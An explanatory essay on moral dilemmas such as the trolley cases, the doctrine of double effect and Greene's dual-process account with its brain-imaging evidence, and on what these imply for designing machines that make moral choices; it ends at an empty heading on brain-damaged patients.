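# What Human Moral Dilemma Solving Can Teach About Machine Moral Reasoning

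## Moral dilemmas, and what a machine's designer might learn from them

A moral dilemma is a choice in which strong moral reasons count against every option. Philosophers have long used dilemmas to test moral theories, and psychologists and neuroscientists have used them to study how people tell right from wrong. Engineers now face them too, because they build machines whose actions can help one person while leaving another worse off, such as self-driving cars, programs that match donated kidneys to patients, and chatbots that people consult about their lives. All these fields bear on what, if anything, the designers of such machines can learn from the way people handle dilemmas.

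The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* defines reasoning as explicit thinking in which someone, guided by her assessment of the reasons, tries to reach a well-supported answer to a well-defined question. People often judge a dilemma without reasoning in this sense. They see at once what seems right and may have no argument in mind. A machine that reproduces their judgements has therefore not necessarily reproduced any reasoning.

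### Two senses of "dilemma"

Experimental psychologists use the term "moral dilemma" loosely, for any choice that trades one moral value against another. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane, in *Moral Dilemmas*, object that this is too broad. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for coffee, and on the way you see a child collapse in the street. You cannot both keep the promise and help the child, but calling this a dilemma would sound ridiculous. In their wide sense of the term, a dilemma is a choice in which there is a strong moral reason against every option and it is fitting for the person choosing to feel torn. A man who learns that his brother has committed a serious crime, and must decide whether to go to the police, faces a dilemma of this kind. He may become certain that he should report it, but the choice is still a dilemma because he still has obligations to his brother.

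On this definition, a dilemma depends on which reasons apply, not on anyone's feelings. Someone who must choose between two innocent lives faces a dilemma even if they are too callous to feel torn. So we can ask how a machine should handle such a choice without first settling whether it feels anything.

In the strict sense, a dilemma is a choice in which every option is wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, a person faces one when morality requires her to do each of two things, she can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. For example, a defence lawyer must keep her client's secrets, but she must also tell the court if the client lies under oath. If the client lies, she cannot do both, and if neither duty overrides the other, she does wrong whichever she chooses.

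Philosophers disagree about whether any choice is like that. Immanuel Kant, John Stuart Mill and W. D. Ross all assumed that a sound moral theory would rule it out, and a short argument supports them. Suppose that the lawyer ought to keep the secret, that she ought to inform the court, and that she cannot do both. Two principles seem hard to deny: anyone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both, and anyone who ought to do something can do it. By the first principle, the lawyer ought to both keep the secret and inform the court. By the second, she can do both, which contradicts the supposition that she cannot. Believers in strict dilemmas therefore have to give up at least one of the two principles, and several have done so.

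Philosophers who deny that strict dilemmas exist have to explain why the hardest cases don't qualify. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp orders Sophie to choose which of her two children will die, and says he will have both killed if she refuses. One reply is that Sophie does nothing wrong, because morality requires her to save one child or the other, and she can do that. Theories that compare the strength of reasons rule out strict dilemmas more directly. As *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* points out, the stronger reasons cannot favour both of two competing actions, so morality requires at most one of them.

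This dispute matters in practice to anyone who writes rules for a machine. The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed that a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people could obey all of them in all circumstances. The lawyer's two duties are consistent by this definition, because they never conflict in a world where clients never lie. But they still conflict for a lawyer whose client has just lied. Similarly, a programmer who proves that a machine's rules are consistent in this sense has not shown that the machine will never have to break one.

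Moral residue is the regret, guilt or duty to make amends that remains after a justified choice in a dilemma. Ross noticed something similar but milder in ordinary life. He observed that someone who rightly breaks a trivial promise in order to help a person in need should still make it up to whoever was expecting him. Some philosophers treat moral residue as evidence that strict dilemmas exist.

### Switch and Footbridge

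Much of the research concerns sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several others. The most famous derive from *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967), which describes the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from a track where five men are working to a track where there is one. Foot compared him with a judge who could stop a murderous riot by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Each would exchange one life for five, yet we say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one, while most of us are appalled at what the judge is considering. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) replaced the driver with a bystander and added a case on a bridge. Her two cases are now usually called Switch and Footbridge.

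In Switch, a trolley is running out of control towards five workmen on the track. The brakes have failed and the driver has fainted. You are walking beside the track and can reach a switch. If you throw it, the trolley will turn onto a side track and kill one workman there. If you do nothing, it will kill the five.

In Footbridge, an out-of-control trolley is again heading for five workmen, and you are standing on a bridge over the track. Only a very heavy weight in its path will stop it. A very large man next to you is leaning over the railing. If you push him onto the track, the trolley will kill him and stop before it reaches the five. If you do nothing, it will kill them.

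Thomson thought that the bystander may throw the switch, and everyone she asked about the second case said that you may not push the man. Most people share both verdicts, according to a column on the puzzle in the New Statesman (2025). The numbers are the same in both cases, so if anything justifies the two verdicts, it must be some other difference. The oldest candidate is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harm foreseen as a side effect can be permissible where the same harm intended as a means or an end is not.

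Demaree-Cotton and Kahane object that the usual moral dilemma experiment allows two options at a single moment, whereas people outside the laboratory can act more than once. Someone who will not push the man can look for another way to save the five, make amends for the harm, or try to stop such a situation from arising again. An engineer designing a machine has even more room to find alternatives, because she makes most of her decisions, including how good the brakes should be, before an emergency arises.

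### Consequentialist, deontological and contractualist ethics

Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if it has the best overall outcome. Its best-known version, utilitarianism, measures outcomes by well-being, though psychologists usually call any consequentialist judgement "utilitarian". If five deaths are worse than one and nothing else in the outcome differs, a consequentialist throws the switch and also pushes the man. Many utilitarians would add that people should be reluctant to kill, because people with that reluctance tend to produce better results over a lifetime.

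Deontological ethics holds that duties and rights limit what anyone may do for the sake of a good outcome. Thomson writes that "rights trump utilities", and on her account saving five lives does not by itself justify killing someone. Deontologists can still permit some sacrifices. Thomson permits the bystander to turn the trolley because he redirects a danger that already exists and throwing the switch does not in itself infringe any right of the one workman.

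Contractualism is the view that an action is right if the people it affects would agree to it under fair conditions. A contractualist might imagine the six people in Footbridge before any of them knows who will be on the track and who on the bridge, and ask what rule about pushing they would accept. The number of lives saved matters only as much as it would matter to them, and they might also care about being able to stand on a bridge safely.

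### What people judge and what is right

Each of these theories answers the normative question of how people should decide. How people actually decide is a descriptive question, which experiments and surveys can address. *Computational ethics* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which the answers differed. A German commission, set up in 2016 to choose principles for self-driving cars, prohibited using victims' ages to decide whom to save, but research on public opinion found that people were typically willing to spare the young over the old.

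That finding does not refute the commission. Getting from "most people would spare the young" to "cars should spare the young" requires a further premise, perhaps that majorities should settle such matters or that most people are reliable judges of how much age matters. Either premise may be true, but a survey about age cannot establish it, because the survey only records what people think. People's opinions can also rest on mistakes. Awad and colleagues point out that most people have no idea how much pain and inconvenience dialysis involves or how long a patient can live on it, and their views about who should receive a kidney would probably shift if they knew.

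Descriptive findings can still matter to a normative decision. If the public would reject a policy outright, it may fail even if the argument for it is sound. When two moral theories are equally well supported, people's judgements might settle the choice between them.

### Lessons about answers, procedure and method

A designer could hope to learn which answers a machine should give. Most people would turn the trolley in Switch, so she might program a car that cannot stop in time to steer towards the smaller group. This is sound only if there is good reason to follow the popular verdict, whether because it is right or for some other reason, and if the situation on the road resembles Switch in whatever respect makes turning the trolley acceptable.

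A designer could instead copy how people reach their answers. When no established rule fits a situation, people sometimes ask what would happen if everybody acted the same way. A machine could run that check in situations no survey has covered. However, a faithful copy of human thinking could also include its errors.

Moral dilemmas may also teach a designer about method, that is, which judgements to trust when she is working out what the machine ought to do. *Of trolleys and self-driving cars* distinguishes this from a lesson about answers. The article treats the trolley problem as a paradox with an optimistic and a pessimistic solution. On the optimistic solution, our case intuitions (immediate judgements about particular cases, such as that pushing the man is wrong) respond to morally relevant differences, and anyone who identified those differences could apply them to cars. On the pessimistic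 solution, the intuitions don't respond to anything morally relevant. The article finds the pessimistic solution more plausible. If that is correct, the designer still doesn't learn what cars should do, but she has a reason to give less weight to her immediate reactions to imagined crashes.

### How to build a machine that handles moral choices

In one approach, programmers write a moral theory or a code of rules in a form that a computer can use to work out what to do in each case. People can inspect and debate these principles, but applying them is difficult. The consequences of an action have no natural end in space or time, so a program that counts them needs a cutoff. A rule such as "do not harm" doesn't settle what a care robot should do when its owner refuses his medicine.

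Another approach is to train the machine on decisions people have made until it gives similar ones. Nobody then has to write down what those people may be unable to put into words. But it is hard to say why such a program decided as it did, or what it will do in a case unlike its examples. Awad and colleagues raise this difficulty about medical rationing in an outbreak of a new disease, where there may be no closely similar human decisions to learn from.

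Mixtures of the two fix some values in advance and let the machine learn how to apply them. For example, a robot in an old man's home might have firm instructions to respect both his privacy and his health, and learn from him how long he can go without moving before it should call a relative.

Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, are mostly mixtures too. A language model estimates which word, or part of a word, is likely to come next in a text. Developers first train it on an enormous quantity of human writing. At each point the model predicts the next word, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the numbers inside the program, often billions of them, to make the actual next word more probable. The developers then train it further on examples of good answers, and on comparisons in which people, or other models following written guidelines, mark one answer as better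 than another. The model replies to a question by producing one word, or part of a word, at a time. It can answer the Footbridge dilemma without anyone having written code about trolleys.

### Stating a moral theory as an algorithm

Awad and colleagues want moral theories in a form that both psychologists and engineers can use, a project they call computational ethics. They follow David Marr, who described vision as a process that turns one kind of information into another, precisely enough for engineers to program it. Similarly, they want a moral theory to take a specified input and return a definite judgement. But most theories of moral judgement are stated in words and predict little more than that people will choose one option more often in some circumstances than in others.

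The trolley cases show how much a designer must specify for a program to match human moral judgments. Take a simple program that receives two numbers, the deaths if you act and the deaths if you do not, and recommends whichever option has fewer. Switch and Footbridge both give it the input (1, 5), so it must return the same verdict on both. Changing its rule will not help, because a function cannot give two outputs for one input. To match most people's judgments, which differ between the two cases, the programmer has to add something to the input, such as whether you push the victim or whether your plan would work without him, and define it exactly enough for a machine to detect. Thomson wrote that there is no precision to be had in the ideas in her own solution, and she was content for the theory to be unclear in the cases where people are unclear too. A program that has to act still needs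 a way to decide those cases.

Psychologists have developed something closer to an algorithm for the thought "what if everybody did that?", which they call universalisation. Awad and colleagues describe a version with three steps: count the people who want to do the action and are in a position to do it, estimate the effects if all of them did, and convert that estimate into a degree of moral acceptability. One person who cuts across a lawn leaves no mark, but if four hundred a day would like to do the same, the estimated effect is a ruined lawn. The third step needs a formula. For descriptive purposes, a psychologist can fit the formula to people's answers, but a designer who wants the machine to be right has a normative aim and needs some further justification for it.

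Their longest example is kidney exchange, in which a program decides which patients receive which donated kidneys. An obvious aim is to maximise the number of transplants, but several allocations may reach the same maximum while saving different people. To choose among them, researchers can ask the public which features of a patient should count (urgency, say) and which should not (race), have people choose between pairs of imaginary patients, and estimate from those choices how much weight each feature carries. The program's main goal would thus come from utilitarian theory and its tie-breaker from a survey. The designers would then check the program's decisions. If it favoured patients in good general health, for example, it would work against poorer patients, who tend to have more illnesses besides kidney failure, and the designers would have to change it.

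Awad and colleagues model this back-and-forth on reflective equilibrium, a method from moral philosophy in which one compares general principles with judgements about particular cases and revises one or the other until they agree. In their version, the principles are written in code or mathematics, and the judgements come from representative samples of experts and the public. The goal of agreement does not determine whether to revise the principle or the judgement. If a program that counts lives recommends pushing the man in Footbridge and nearly everyone surveyed objects, its designers could restore agreement either by adding a factor to the rule or by discounting the objection. To choose between them, they would have to know what prompts people to object and whether it matters morally.

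## The principles behind trolley verdicts

Philosophers have spent more than fifty years looking for a principle that permits turning the trolley in Switch and forbids pushing the man in Footbridge. Psychologists have looked for the rule people actually follow, which may differ from that principle. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, reports that the philosopher Frances Kamm states the problem more generally. She asks why some people, using some methods, may kill a few to save many, while others, using other methods, may not kill the same few to save the same many.

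Three further cases have caused trouble for the proposed answers.

In Transplant, a surgeon has five patients who will die today without new organs. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for a check-up. The surgeon could save all five by cutting him up, but the man does not consent. Everyone Thomson asked said the surgeon must not operate.

Loop is like Switch, except that the side track curves round and rejoins the main one. The trolley would come back and kill the five from the other direction, but the man on the side track is heavy enough to stop it.

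Trapdoor is like Footbridge, except that the man is standing on a trapdoor. You drop him onto the track by throwing a switch, without touching him.

### Harming people and failing to help them

Foot based her answer on the distinction between negative duties not to harm people, for example by killing or robbing them, and positive duties to help them. She held that negative duties are generally stricter. In her example, a parent may not commit murder to get food for their starving children, even though few positive duties are stronger than the duty to feed them.

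Foot's tram driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers. Both of his duties are negative duties not to injure, so he should do the least injury he can. The surgeon in Transplant would be injuring one person to meet a positive duty to help five, and the negative duty is stricter, so he may not operate. The same distinction explains why a doctor may divide a scarce drug among five patients who each need a fifth of it, and let a sixth patient who needs all of it die. The doctor injures nobody, and she has a positive duty to each of the six.

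Foot's principle runs into trouble when a bystander replaces the driver. If the bystander does nothing, he lets the five die but does not kill them. If he throws the switch, he kills one person to help five, as the surgeon would. Foot's principle therefore seems to forbid turning the trolley in Switch. Thomson was confident that the bystander may turn it, and concluded that killing one is not always worse than letting five die.

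Counting killings doesn't solve the problem either. Thomson imagines that the surgeon himself poisoned the five patients, hoping to inherit their money, and now repents. He will have killed one person if he operates and five if he doesn't. She still thinks he plainly may not cut up the young man.

### Redirecting a danger

In *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (1976), Thomson proposed that people may redistribute a danger by doing something to the danger, such as turning a trolley, but not by doing something to a person. She later said she had blundered around in the dark in that paper. Her 1985 article sets two conditions. The agent must save the five by making what threatens them threaten the one instead, and the means used to do this must not themselves infringe an important right of the one.

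Transplant fails the first condition, because organ failure threatens the five patients and the surgeon does not transfer it to the young man. Thomson uses two cases about poisonous fumes to show that this condition can change the verdict. In one, a ceiling is about to fall on five patients, and the pump that would hold it up releases fumes into another patient's room. She says we may not start the pump. In the other, fumes from the building next door are drifting towards five patients, and she thinks we may deflect them towards one.

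Footbridge meets the first condition, since the trolley that threatened the five ends up threatening the man. It fails the second because toppling someone off a bridge infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt. By contrast, a bystander who turned the trolley onto a side track would not have wronged the workman there if it somehow missed him.

Loop meets both conditions, and Thomson accepts that result. She doubts that an extra bit of track could make a major moral difference.

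Thomson did not discuss Trapdoor, but she considered a similar case, in which the man is leaning on a low handrail and you can make him fall by wobbling it. Wobbling a handrail infringes nobody's rights, so the second condition seems to permit it. Thomson replied that your means include everything you must succeed in doing for the plan to work. The plan works only if the wobble topples the man, and toppling him infringes his rights. Her reply also applies to Trapdoor.

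These conditions fit all of Thomson's own verdicts, but she admitted that she did not see clearly why morality should make an exception for redirected dangers. Part of her case for the exception was that it permits what seems clearly permissible and forbids what seems clearly impermissible. Only someone who already trusts the verdicts has reason to accept the principle on that basis, so it cannot give the verdicts much independent support.

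### Thomson changes her mind

In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), Thomson withdrew her earlier view that the bystander may turn the trolley onto the workman. She added a third track with the bystander himself on it, so that he can do nothing, turn the trolley onto the workman, or turn it onto himself. According to a summary by Oxford University Press, she argues that giving up his own life would be admirable but not morally required. Turning the trolley onto the workman would be unacceptable, because he would be making someone else die for his good deed when he could have sacrificed himself. Thomson then argues that if he may not turn the trolley onto the workman when he has three options, he may not do so when he has only the first two.

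If Thomson's later view is right, Foot's principle no longer gives the wrong answer about Switch. Kamm (2024) writes that, on this view, the distinction between killing and letting die may eliminate the trolley problem.

Shaver, in *Character and the Trolley*, objects to a central step, the inference that imposing a cost is wrong if someone cannot decently regard himself as entitled to impose it. Someone who would not accept even a blackened toenail to save five strangers would be hypocritical to blacken another person's toenail to save them, but doing so could still be permissible. His unwillingness is evidence about his character, not about whether the act is permissible. The objection seems right, so diverting the trolley in Switch remains permissible unless there is some other argument against it.

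### The conditions of double effect

The doctrine of double effect usually comes with four conditions. An act with a good effect and a bad effect is permissible if:

1. the act is not wrong in itself, apart from its effects;
2. the agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one, though she may foresee it;
3. the bad effect is not her means to the good one;
4. the good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

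Without the fourth condition, people could excuse any harm they did not strictly intend. Foot mentions merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous. They did not intend anyone's death, but earning a living does not justify killing customers.

The doctrine permits Switch because the workman's death does nothing to save the five. It forbids Transplant and Footbridge, where the agent needs the victim's body. Foot illustrates the difference by what her tram driver and judge would do if their victims survived. If the man on the narrow track found a foothold, the driver would not leap off and kill him with a crowbar. The judge needs the innocent man dead, so he would have to kill him another way if the hanging failed.

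Foot nevertheless rejected the doctrine because of a hypothetical case in which a hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but the process releases lethal fumes into the room of a patient who cannot be moved. His death does not help save the five, so the case seems to meet all four conditions, yet she thought it clearly wrong to make the gas. Her own principle forbids it, since the hospital would be injuring one patient to help the others.

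Loop poses the opposite problem for the doctrine, which seems to forbid an act that Thomson and many others think permissible. If the man were not on the side track, turning the trolley would save nobody, so hitting him looks like a means of saving the five. Kamm defends turning the trolley by distinguishing between doing something in order to produce an effect and doing it because the effect will occur. The bystander turns the trolley to get it away from the five, and he is willing to do so because the man will stop it from coming back. On her view, which she calls the doctrine of triple effect, he need not intend to hit the man.

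### What people say about the cases

All these arguments start from verdicts that philosophers took to be widely shared. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, tested three of them with 70,000 volunteers in a section of the Moral Machine, a website built mainly for a survey about self-driving cars. Each volunteer saw illustrated versions of Switch, Loop and Footbridge in random order and chose what "the man in blue" should do. Averaged across countries, 81% chose to sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. This ranking was the same in all 42 countries.

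The figure for Footbridge is surprisingly high, and the sample may be part of the reason. Among the roughly 20,000 volunteers who gave personal details, 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32 and 73% had been to college. Volunteers were also asked what the agent should do, whereas Thomson asked whether he may act. Someone who thinks he may act but need not could give either answer to the question about what he should do. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many people in each country think the push is permissible. The order of the three cases is better evidence, because the same people answered the same question about each.

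Approval varied considerably between countries. It was higher in the United States than in China or Japan, and higher in countries where people find it easy to form new relationships. Awad and colleagues suggest that where friends are hard to replace, people avoid a view that could make them seem untrustworthy. Smaller societies also differ from one another. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which indigenous people from a remote valley in Papua favoured sacrifice less than Canadians did, whereas *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of sacrifice among horticulturalists in Nicaragua.

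Switch and Footbridge differ in two ways that could explain why people judge them differently. In Footbridge, the man's body is the means of saving the five, and the agent uses personal force on him, meaning the force of the agent's own muscles. Trapdoor removes only the personal force. In *Pushing Moral Buttons* (2009), the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues found that about three in ten people approved of pushing the man and about six in ten approved of dropping him through a trapdoor. Pushing him with a pole was about as unpopular as pushing him by hand, so the lack of physical contact does not explain why the trapdoor was more acceptable.

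Greene's team also found that personal force mattered more when the harm was a means than when it was a side effect. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiments in 45 countries and found that personal force lowered approval in every cultural group they examined. In the Western group, it again mattered more when the harm was a means, but the evidence for this difference was inconclusive in the Eastern and Southern groups.

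The table compares the three principles with these answers. The figures for Switch, Loop and Footbridge come from Awad and colleagues.

| Case | Foot's duties | Thomson's 1985 conditions | Double effect | People in favour of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Forbid | Permit | Permits | 81% |
| Loop | Forbid | Permit | Forbids, on the usual reading | 72% |
| Trapdoor | Forbid | Forbid | Forbids | About 60% (Greene) |
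| Footbridge | Forbid | Forbid | Forbids | 51%; about 30% (Greene) |
| Transplant | Forbid | Forbid | Forbids | None of those Thomson asked |

Thomson's conditions come closest to matching people's verdicts, but they forbid Trapdoor, which a majority accepted. A principle could match that majority by forbidding personal force. But it is hard to see why a killing should be worse because the killer used his muscles instead of a switch. Some philosophers take this as a reason to distrust the verdicts.

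### Moral grammar

John Mikhail, a legal scholar and philosopher, compares moral judgement with grammar to explain how people reach these verdicts so quickly. English speakers can tell at once that a sentence is badly formed, though most could not state the rule it breaks. Mikhail thinks people apply moral rules in a similar way.

On his hypothesis, the mind first converts a story into a structured description. It puts the events in order, works out which caused which, and marks some effects as good and others as bad. Then it infers what the agent intended, presuming that he was aiming at the good effects unless there is evidence to the contrary. The result is a tree whose trunk runs from the agent's bodily movement through his means to his goal, with side effects branching off. The mind then applies rules much like those of criminal law, including prohibitions on killing and on battery (touching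 someone harmfully without consent), along with a version of double effect.

The rules treat Switch and Footbridge differently because their trees differ. In the tree for Switch, the trunk runs from throwing the switch, through turning the trolley, to saving the five, and the workman's death is on a branch. In the tree for Footbridge, the push and the collision are both on the trunk.

Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, tested this idea with two versions of Loop. In one, a heavy man on the side track stops the trolley. In the other, a heavy object stops it, and a man standing in front of the object dies as a side effect. The stories are otherwise nearly identical. In the first version, 56% of people judged it permissible to turn the trolley, compared with 72% in the second. Most people who judged such a pair differently could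 not adequately justify the difference, as the comparison with grammar would suggest.

The consistent order across 42 countries also fits the hypothesis. Awad and colleagues think it points to basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms, but *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* argues that they offer no evidence for this. Different cultures could have arrived at similar norms. Trapdoor is a more direct problem for the hypothesis. Its tree has the same shape as Footbridge's, with the man's fall and the collision on the trunk. Rules about means and side effects therefore cannot explain why so many more people accept Trapdoor, so moral grammar is at best one part of the explanation.

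### Double effect as a program

Mikhail's hypothesis is about people, but a computer can carry out the same kind of analysis if someone supplies the description. A program that receives a causal diagram as well as the numbers of deaths can distinguish Switch from Footbridge, which the simple program in the previous section could not do because it received only the numbers.

Let *A* be 1 if the agent acts, *H* be 1 if the trolley hits the one person, and *S* be 1 if the five survive. Each is otherwise 0. The equations for *H* and *S* show what each directly depends on. In Switch, both depend on the act: *H* = *A* and *S* = *A*. In Footbridge, the five survive only if the trolley hits the man, so *H* = *A* and *S* = *H*.

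The program now checks the four conditions in turn.

1. It looks up the act on a list of forbidden acts. Suppose that neither throwing a switch nor pushing someone is on the list.
2. It looks up what the agent intends. Suppose that in both cases the list contains only the survival of the five.
3. It tests whether the bad effect is a means. To do this it sets *H* to 0, as if the trolley had passed through the one without touching him, leaves *A* at 1, and calculates *S* again. If *S* falls to 0, the good effect depended on the bad one.
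4. It adds up the values. If each life counts as 1, the total is 5*S* − *H*. Acting gives 5 − 1 = 4 in both cases, and doing nothing gives 0.

Only the third check separates the two cases:

| Case | Equations | *S* when the agent acts | *S* when the agent acts but *H* is set to 0 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | *H* = *A*, *S* = *A* | 1 | 1 | Permitted |
| Footbridge | *H* = *A*, *S* = *H* | 1 | 0 | Forbidden |
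| Loop | *H* = *A*, *S* = *A* × *H* | 1 | 0 | Forbidden |

The program shares the doctrine's problems as well as its successes. In Loop, the five survive only if the bystander turns the trolley and it hits the man, so the equation for *S* multiplies the variables for these two events. Trapdoor has the same equations as Footbridge, so the program forbids it too. If *H* stands for the death of the patient in the next room, Foot's gas case has the same equations as Switch, so the program permits it.

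*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) describes one working system of this kind. It expresses the doctrine's conditions in a formal logic that can represent what an agent believes and intends, what it ought to do, and how events change the world over time. The act must not be forbidden, its net benefit must exceed a chosen threshold, the agent must intend some good effect and no bad one, and no bad effect may be a means to a good one. An automated theorem prover, a program that searches for logical proofs, then checks whether an action meets these conditions. In simulations of the two standard trolley cases, the system permitted flipping the switch and forbade pushing a person.

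They propose that engineers either build a machine around the doctrine from the start or add the test as a separate layer that checks an existing system's actions. That system could be a neural network, but it would have to expose the information the test needs. A language model that only produces text does not supply a list of its intentions or a diagram of the outcomes it predicts.

HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents), a project by Felix Lindner, Martin Mose Bentzen and Bernhard Nebel, uses models closer to the equations above. The designer lists the available actions, their possible consequences, the equations connecting them, the value of each consequence and which consequences the agent intends. The software can then apply either double effect or a utilitarian rule to the same situation, which makes it easy to see where the two disagree.

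In both systems, much of the difficult work happens before the test begins, when someone decides which acts are wrong in themselves and how much each outcome is worth. A robot on a real bridge would also have to work out from its sensors whether a man's body would stop the trolley, and the answer would seldom be certain. The robot's intentions might be easier to find than a person's if it chooses actions by planning, because the plan records which effects it needs to reach its goal, but someone must still decide how to describe those effects.

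That last decision can reverse the verdict. Suppose the designer of the Footbridge program lists the man's death as the bad effect and treats the collision as neutral. Let *D* be 1 if he dies, so that *D* = *H*, while *S* = *H* as before. The program sets *D* to 0 and calculates *S* again. The trolley still hits the man and stops, so the five survive. The program therefore classifies his death as a side effect and permits the push. Foot saw the same problem in 1967, when she imagined trapped cave explorers who blow up a man blocking the exit and explain that they only wanted to blast him out of the way. She thought defenders of double effect would rightly reject that excuse, because blowing someone up is too close to killing him to count as a separate effect. She added that they would have considerable difficulty saying how close is too close, which a programmer has to specify for the machine.

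## The dual-process account and its evidence from the brain

Joshua Greene, whose Trapdoor results pose a problem for moral grammar, thinks people judge Switch and Footbridge differently mainly because they feel differently about them. According to his dual-process account, automatic emotional responses and controlled reasoning compete in moral judgement. Automatic processes are fast and effortless, like flinching at a loud noise, while controlled processes are slower and deliberate, like long division. Controlled processes also use working memory, the limited store that holds information while people think about it.

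### How the two processes produce a verdict

On Greene's account, if you were standing on the bridge beside the large man, the thought of pushing him would immediately feel bad. This feeling is a response to the action and depends relatively little on what the action would achieve. You can also reason that five deaths are worse than one, which counts in favour of pushing. Most people follow the feeling and judge that it would be wrong to push him. Anyone who approves has to override the feeling, which takes time and effort. The thought of throwing a switch provokes a much weaker feeling, so in Switch people usually follow the reasoning.

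Greene's team compare this conflict with the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's ink. When the word "red" appears in green ink, people are slow to say "green" because they automatically read the word. Similarly, people who approve of pushing the man should be slow to answer.

The account links deontological judgements to automatic emotion and consequentialist judgements to controlled reasoning. Under it, people who approve of the push need not be utilitarians, since they may simply have compared the numbers of deaths.

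To test the account, researchers need to know in advance which dilemmas will provoke the feeling. In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, Greene and colleagues (2001) called a dilemma "personal" if the action could reasonably be expected to cause serious bodily harm, the harm would fall on a particular person or group, and it would not result from deflecting an existing threat onto someone else. Footbridge meets all three conditions. Switch fails the third, which they based on Thomson's idea about redirecting danger. They called this definition a "first cut", and Greene's later experiments pointed to a different trigger, the use of personal force to harm someone as a means to an end.

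### What a brain scan can show

Much of the early evidence came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen. These changes follow neural activity by about four to six seconds. Researchers compare the average signal during two tasks and look for regions where it differs. The table lists the main regions in Greene's account.

| Region | Location | Role in the account |
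|---|---|---|
| Amygdala | Two almond-shaped clusters deep in the brain | Produces the first negative response to a harmful act |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | Upper, outer part of the frontal lobes | Supports controlled reasoning |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | Inner surface of the frontal lobes | Detects conflict between the two processes |
| Ventromedial prefrontal cortex | Low in the middle of the frontal lobes | Weighs the emotional response against the outcome, in the revised account |
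| Medial prefrontal cortex, posterior cingulate cortex and temporoparietal junction | Along the midline, and where the temporal and parietal lobes meet | Emotional response, in the original account; imagining the scene, in the revised one |

A brain scan shows that a region is more active during one task than another. To conclude from this that people were feeling an emotion, researchers need a further step called reverse inference. They reason that because the region is active when people feel emotions, and it was active during the task, these people were feeling an emotion. This inference is weaker the more often the region is active when people are not feeling emotions.

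For example, suppose a region is active in 80% of tasks that arouse emotion and in 60% of tasks that do not. If we start by thinking a dilemma is equally likely to arouse emotion or not, seeing the region active raises the probability of emotion from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or about 57%. If the region were active in only 5% of unemotional tasks, the probability would rise to about 94%.

Most of the regions in the table are closer to the first case, because they take part in many kinds of thinking. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) quotes a critic, Klein, who concluded that this makes the imaging results "an extremely weak test" of the account. Scans alone also cannot show that activity in a region causes a judgement.

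### The imaging studies of 2001 and 2004

The 2001 study had two experiments, each with nine undergraduates. Each person lay in a scanner and judged 60 dilemmas by pressing a button for "appropriate" or "inappropriate". Besides Footbridge, the personal dilemmas included a version of Transplant and a case of throwing people off a sinking lifeboat. The impersonal ones included Switch and a case of keeping the money from a lost wallet. A third group involved non-moral choices, such as whether to travel by bus or train.

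Personal dilemmas produced more activity than the others in the medial prefrontal cortex, the posterior cingulate cortex and an area near the temporoparietal junction, all of which earlier research had linked to emotion. They produced less activity in areas linked to working memory, though the second experiment did not replicate this result for one of them, in the right frontal lobe.

The second experiment also measured response times. In personal dilemmas, people took longer to approve of the action than to reject it, as the comparison with the Stroop task predicts. In the other dilemmas there was no significant difference. People might simply be slow to give unusual answers, so Greene's team included personal dilemmas in which most people approve of the harm. In one, enemy soldiers will find and kill you, your baby and several others unless you smother the baby to stop it crying. Most participants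 approved of smothering it, and in such cases they still took longer than people who gave the usual answer to Footbridge.

The link between these brain areas and emotion was weaker than it seemed. In an additional test with five people, emotional words did not significantly activate the areas that personal dilemmas had activated. Greene's team took this as evidence that the dilemmas did more than expose people to upsetting words. But it is also a reason to doubt that activity in these areas is a sign of emotion. Greene now interprets these areas as part of the default mode network, a set of regions that people use to remember the past and imagine scenes.

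*The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004) followed, and examined personal dilemmas more closely. A table in Fu, Song and colleagues (2026), *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non‐Dilemma Contexts*, lists 38 participants for the study. Greene's team found that difficult personal dilemmas, such as the crying baby dilemma, engaged the anterior cingulate and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex more than easy ones did. The dorsolateral region was also more active when people approved of the harm than when they rejected it.

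This comparison is more informative than the one from 2001 because it relates brain activity to people's answers as well as to the type of dilemma. However, a posterior cingulate area the team associated with emotion was also more active when people approved of the harm. The team admitted that this was a problem for the simple view that reasoning produces one kind of judgement and emotion the other. As Quinlan and Cohen point out, the team also did not report more activity in emotional areas when people rejected the harm.

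### Patients with brain damage

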